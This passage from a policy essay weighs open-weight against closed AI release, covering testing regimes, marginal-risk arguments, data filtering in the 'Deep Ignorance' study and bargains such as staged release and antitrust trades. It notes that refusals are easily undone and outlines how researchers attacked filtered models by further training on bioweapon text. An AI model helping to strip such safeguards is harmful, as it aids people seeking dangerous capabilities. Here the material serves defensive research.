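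| Arrangement | Who tests | What the public sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Government, if the developer volunteers | Not the framework itself | Unknown |
| Massachusetts bill backed by Anthropic | Independent testers, every six months | Reports on the findings | The state can sue companies that don't comply |
| Meta's own framework | Meta, using criteria its board is to approve | A summary of results at release, a full report later | Meta doesn't release the model |

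People would also disagree about where to set the threshold, since those who accept the same score can still tolerate different levels of risk. SmarterX, a company that advises businesses on AI, expects the effect of the government's reviews to depend largely on definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model and whether officials treat open models differently. A company whose model falls just outside the definition of a frontier model would not be tested.

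The least settled question is what should happen when a model fails a test. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release, but that it disputed the seriousness of a security flaw the White House raised in its own model in June. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same things. This is an argument about marginal risk, and the developer of an open model that failed a test would make it too. If regulators accept it, no model could fail once a similar one was available, but if they reject it, a developer may have to withhold a model while its users download an equivalent from someone else.

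Passing a test before release also gives less assurance for an open model. Bateman and colleagues observe that such tests can't predict every later use of a general-purpose model. If a dangerous use is discovered after release, only the developer of a closed model can withdraw it. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to demand a wider safety margin for open models. Open-weight advocates will see that demand as the assumption that closed models are safer by default.

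### Making the model less dangerous

People who can't agree on how to trade safety against openness may still agree on a change that gives them more of both. The most promising one so far is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data. An attacker can easily undo a model's refusals, but it is harder to add knowledge the model never had.

For *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then attacked the models by training them further on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards had withstood. The researchers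 saw no loss in unrelated abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

The filter also threw out many harmless documents, and the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Muse Spark Open has about 118 times as many parameters as the test models, and Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They also doubt that filtering can separate overlapping abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems, so it might ease the dispute over biology but do little for the one over hacking.

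The exchange test shows how far such a method could help without changing anyone's estimate or values. In case one, the safety advocate expected a release to cause 10,000 deaths a year and valued its benefits at 1,000 lives. If filtering cut the risk to a twentieth, she would expect 500 deaths and would favour release. The open-weight advocate already favoured it, and would lose only the useful knowledge that the filter removed. In case two, her ceiling was a thousandth of her own estimate, so filtering would have to cut the risk a thousandfold. Whether a safeguard can end a dispute about values therefore depends on how well it works and how far apart the two people are.

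### Bargains

People who predict different results can sometimes agree on a rule because each expects to do well under it. Suppose a safety advocate thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory trial will find that a model makes novices five times as successful, and an open-weight advocate thinks the chance is 5%. Before the trial, they could agree that the developer will publish the model unless the trial finds such an increase. The open-weight advocate expects to give up very little, and the safety advocate expects the rule to stop the release if the danger is real. The more their predictions differ, the more the rule appeals to both. The agreement fails if either would ignore the result, or if they can't agree on who should run the trial.

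Other bargains require less trust. Ngo, who starts with a strong presumption in favour of open source, would be content for open models to stay a year or two behind closed ones. If they threatened to catch up, he would require developers to give defenders access to a model for a set period before publishing its weights. He wants the length fixed in advance because he thinks red tape and special interests could otherwise drag the process out. An open-weight advocate who distrusts regulators has less to fear from a fixed period than from an official's discretion. Open models may already be close enough to meet Ngo's condition, since the Manhattan Institute puts their lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

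Thinking Machines, an AI company that joined Nvidia's alliance, has proposed opening a model in stages. According to SmarterX, the company would begin with monitored access and move towards publishing the weights only as the evidence allowed. This plan relies more on evidence than Ngo's fixed period does, but it also gives the developer more discretion.

Bateman and colleagues suggest requiring companies to buy large amounts of insurance, so that insurers act as soft regulators. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their estimates are easier to believe than a developer's. But no insurer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so premiums would reflect only the smaller harms they could cover.

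Another proposal, in *Position* (2025), is to require the leading companies to release small "analog" versions of their models so that outside researchers have something to study. The paper's premise is that critics have defeated several safety rules, including a California bill in 2024, by arguing that the rules would slow innovation. Small models would help researchers without releasing a company's strongest capabilities, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to own a model as good as the company's.

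The Manhattan Institute proposes the most detailed trade, in which developers would get antitrust protection in exchange for releasing open-weight models on a schedule. The leading closed developers have a use for that protection. Just Security reports that they have complained for years that antitrust law discourages them from working together on security, and that American regulators made this worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The institute thinks people who build on open models choose Chinese ones partly because American releases are one-off events they can't plan around. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.

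The two sides can make this trade without accepting each other's views of openness. The companies want to cooperate against theft and distillation, and the public would get models that the companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. But only companies that claim the protection would have to publish anything, and von Thun's fear of a safety cartel applies to any law that lets the largest developers cooperate. The scheduled releases would partly address that fear by supplying those developers' competitors with models.

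The trade also depends on independent evaluators finding models that are both useful and safe. The Manhattan Institute says that a published model would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to release, and admits that the zone in which both are possible may be narrow. In symbols, the model's ability A would have to satisfy

C < A < D,

where C is the ability of the best Chinese open model and D is the level at which publishing becomes too dangerous. Someone who measures marginal risk against what is already available will raise D whenever C rises, and will always find some room between them. Someone who sets D at a fixed level will see the room shrink with each Chinese release. For hacking, a safety advocate who thought Mythos Preview too dangerous to publish may believe that it has already gone, because Zhipu's open model is comparable. She could still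 accept the trade for models that are weak at hacking, if anyone would choose them over the Chinese ones.
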